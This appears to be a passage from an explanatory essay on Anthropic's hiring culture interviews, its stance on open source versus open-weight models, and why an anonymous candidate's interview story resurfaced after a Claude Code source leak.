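Most later reports about Anthropic's hiring concern a different conversation from the one the anonymous candidate described, though they seem to support that candidate's account. They cover the culture interview, a separate, non-technical round about a candidate's values. In Exponent's *Infrastructure Software Engineer Interview Experience*, a rejected candidate for a senior infrastructure job lists the recruiter screen and the culture round separately. The candidate had interviewed with about 20 companies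 and found Anthropic very different from the others. They said the culture round "felt like a lawyer call, very interrogative", and that the questions included when they had acted against their own values. Afterwards they wondered whether the job was still worth it.

Bloomberg Businessweek described Anthropic's interview process in May 2026. According to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, candidates go through up to five rounds and may not use AI unless Anthropic says otherwise. The culture interview covers their values, worldview and ethical dilemmas, and is reportedly more intense than similar interviews elsewhere. Anthropic also expects candidates to think critically about the company.

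The Chinese article *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (虎嗅网, June 2026) adds that the culture interviewer can come from any department and can veto a candidate who has passed every technical round. It also says that well-argued criticism of Anthropic raises a candidate's score, while people who mention only superficial risks from AI products rarely pass. The article is secondhand, so these details are less certain. If they are right, the candidate in the resurfaced story might have done better to make the same argument in the culture interview, where the interviewer would have been looking for independent thought. A recruiter on a short first call has a different job and may have less practice with such disagreements.

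In August, Axios' *Scoop* reported that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated by the company. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said Anthropic suggests questions but doesn't fully script them, which could explain the difference.

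One person wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had honestly told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock became worthless. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," they added. This is very similar to the open-source story, where the candidate also had to guess what the other person thought. The two stories make it more believable that Anthropic's interviewers sometimes show disapproval, but we can't tell from either one what decided the outcome.

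The stock question is fairly new. Two former employees told Axios that it had not been part of the process before, and posts on Blind show that candidates were getting it in 2025. The culture interview is older. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, has said the company has had one "since day one".

Boris Cherny gave a more conventional description of what Anthropic wants at a conference in June. *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that he listed generalists, people with low egos, and empiricists who drop an idea when the evidence goes against it. He also wanted employees to feel safe trying something that might turn out badly. None of this involves open source or a candidate's views on AI risk, but it doesn't contradict the other reports, because Cherny was describing a good colleague and Anthropic can ask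 about the mission in another round.

### What Anthropic shares and what it keeps closed

People arguing about the interview often did not distinguish open source from open weights, which let anyone download a trained model, run it on their own computers and modify it. The candidate's reported remark was about infrastructure and tooling, whereas Anthropic's best-known arguments against openness are about weights.

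Anthropic set out those arguments most clearly in July 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline. On 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on Anthropic's website, saying the company had never called for a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and help businesses, developers and researchers.

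He objected to releasing models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. A developer can't easily monitor how an open model is used or keep its safeguards in place, and can't withdraw the weights after releasing them. The letter had argued that broad access helps defenders, but Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to go through mandatory safety tests before release.

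Amodei presented these as general risks of open models, not expressly as Anthropic's reasons for keeping Claude's weights private. They would apply to Claude, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason, since it sells access to the model. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, have warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that supporters of open weights see the loss of control as an advantage, because no single company can decide who uses a model or for what.

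The safety argument is strongest for very capable models and much weaker for ordinary programming tools. Claude Code's harness can't help anyone make a virus without a model behind it, so Amodei's points about weights don't explain why Anthropic keeps the harness closed. Pretraining infrastructure is somewhere in between, because it is harmless on its own but could help other companies train powerful models sooner. A company worried about the speed of AI development might refuse to share it for that reason as well as for commercial ones. Anthropic has that worry, and in July it joined a petition asking the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI.

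This could explain the recruiter's reaction better than hostility to open source does. A remark that seems harmless coming from a web developer may not seem so coming from an applicant who would work on the systems that train Claude. However, Anthropic has not said this was the reason, and the candidate may never have heard the argument.

Anthropic does publish a good deal. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said it had focused on steadily releasing safety research that it believed would be valuable to others in the field. It also created the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* repeats Anthropic's comparison of the protocol to a USB-C port and notes that Claude Code works with open-source plugins and skills. The protocol is more or less what the candidate had asked for, a tooling improvement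 that any developer can use.

Many developers were unimpressed because Anthropic kept the things they most wanted. In *Claude Code Client source leaked*, a thread on a forum for users of business software, one person complained that Anthropic has no open-weight models, often involves its lawyers and tightly restricts how people use its platform. They contrasted this with OpenAI, which has released several open models and sponsors open-source projects. eWeek points out that the public code for OpenAI's Codex also has an open-source license, Apache 2.0.

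The comparison is fair for coding tools but less fair for the companies' most valuable products, because OpenAI and Google also keep their best models closed and depend on selling access to them. Signing Huang's letter did not require them to change that.

### Hiring people who share the mission

Anthropic is open about wanting employees who agree with its purpose. Its careers page lists "Put the mission first" among the company's principles and calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Amodei spends at least a third of his time on the company's culture.

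A practical argument for this is that employees who joined mainly for the shares might press Anthropic to avoid decisions that could cost it money, which it sometimes makes. It refused to give the US military unrestricted use of Claude and lost government contracts, and it limited access to its Mythos model because of the danger of cyberattacks. The pressure has probably grown since Anthropic went public in November. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, writes that the share sale made hundreds of employees millionaires, and that Amodei wants new hires to care about more than money. Amodei also asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, evidently hoping their reasons will influence competitors.

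Supporters also say that shared values make for better employees. The State of AI argues that a candidate's values help predict who will stay and who will speak up when something is wrong. The article's author runs a company that sells hiring tests, so he has an interest in that conclusion. 虎嗅网 reports that 80% of Anthropic's employees stay for at least two years, the highest rate among its peers, and that engineers are eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. These figures don't show that the culture interview works, because Anthropic's value was also rising extremely fast, which gave people a good reason to join and an even better reason to stay until their shares were worth something.

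Technical tests may also be losing their value. In October, Cawley (2026) reported in *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* that one manager had dropped them because Claude outperformed the candidates. If other managers do the same, judgments about character and belief will matter more, and mistakes in those judgments will do more damage.

The main danger is that a company ends up with people who all make the same mistakes. The Information's *The Cult of Anthropic* reports that some researchers call the company's employees "cultish" and that its behavioral interview counts for more than those at other labs. A recruiter told one engineer that few applicants get through it unscathed, and the engineer said Anthropic's recruiters often ask applicants' friends and former colleagues about the applicants' character. In 2023, a Glassdoor reviewer with several good friends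 at Anthropic dropped out of the hiring process partly because it seemed "groupthink-y".

Rewarding candidates for criticizing Anthropic is a sensible precaution against this, if the interviewers mean it. They may find it easier to welcome criticism of a particular decision than doubt about whether the company is special, and the candidate in the resurfaced story seems to have run into sensitivity about the latter.

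Candidates can also rehearse their answers, and according to Axios, some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews. A question about the stock going to zero is easy to prepare for because everyone can guess the answer Anthropic would like. Somebody who doesn't care about safety can give that answer, while the person on Blind who admitted to caring about the money may have hurt their chances. The culture interview also includes questions about past behavior, which are harder to answer falsely but more intrusive.

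The pressure to show commitment can start before a person has joined. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two thirds of his shares to charity and said all the founders had done so. He found the request somewhat ambiguous. He writes from memory and warns readers not to treat his experience as a description of the company. But he uses his own name, unlike the anonymous candidate, and his story shows that a recruiter was raising questions of principle years before the leak.

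Anthropic has good reason to ask whether an applicant could accept a costly safety decision, because the job may require it. It also has good reason to ask an infrastructure engineer to keep its training methods secret. An engineer can keep those secrets and still think the world would be better with more shared tools, just as many people who work on closed products contribute to open-source projects in their spare time. If the recruiter rejected the candidate for that opinion alone, without asking how it would affect their work, that was a poor way to choose an engineer.

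### Why the story came back with the leak

Republic World called the interview and the leak unrelated, and their only connection is Anthropic. The candidate's experience had nothing to do with how a source map got into an npm package, and the leaked code contained nothing about hiring.

The story was funnier and more pointed because Anthropic had just shared half a million lines of its own code by mistake. The leak had already hurt the company's image as the careful AI company. Now a candidate who had apparently got into trouble for wanting to share tools said that Anthropic considered itself one of the few companies to take AI risk seriously.

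Many of the people following the leak were programmers who used open-source software every day, which made them the most likely to care about the interview story. Some were still angry about Anthropic's legal threats to OpenCode, and over the next few days they also learned of the takedowns of legitimate forks and the instructions to hide AI authorship in public projects. The interview story seemed to explain all of these by a single attitude. It was also much easier to follow than an argument about bundlers or copyright, and people could have an opinion on it without reading any code.

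Even if the story was wrong, Anthropic could not easily correct it, because it would have had to work out who the candidate was and then discuss a private job application in public. Its silence left the candidate's version as the only one, and people who already distrusted the company had little reason to doubt it.
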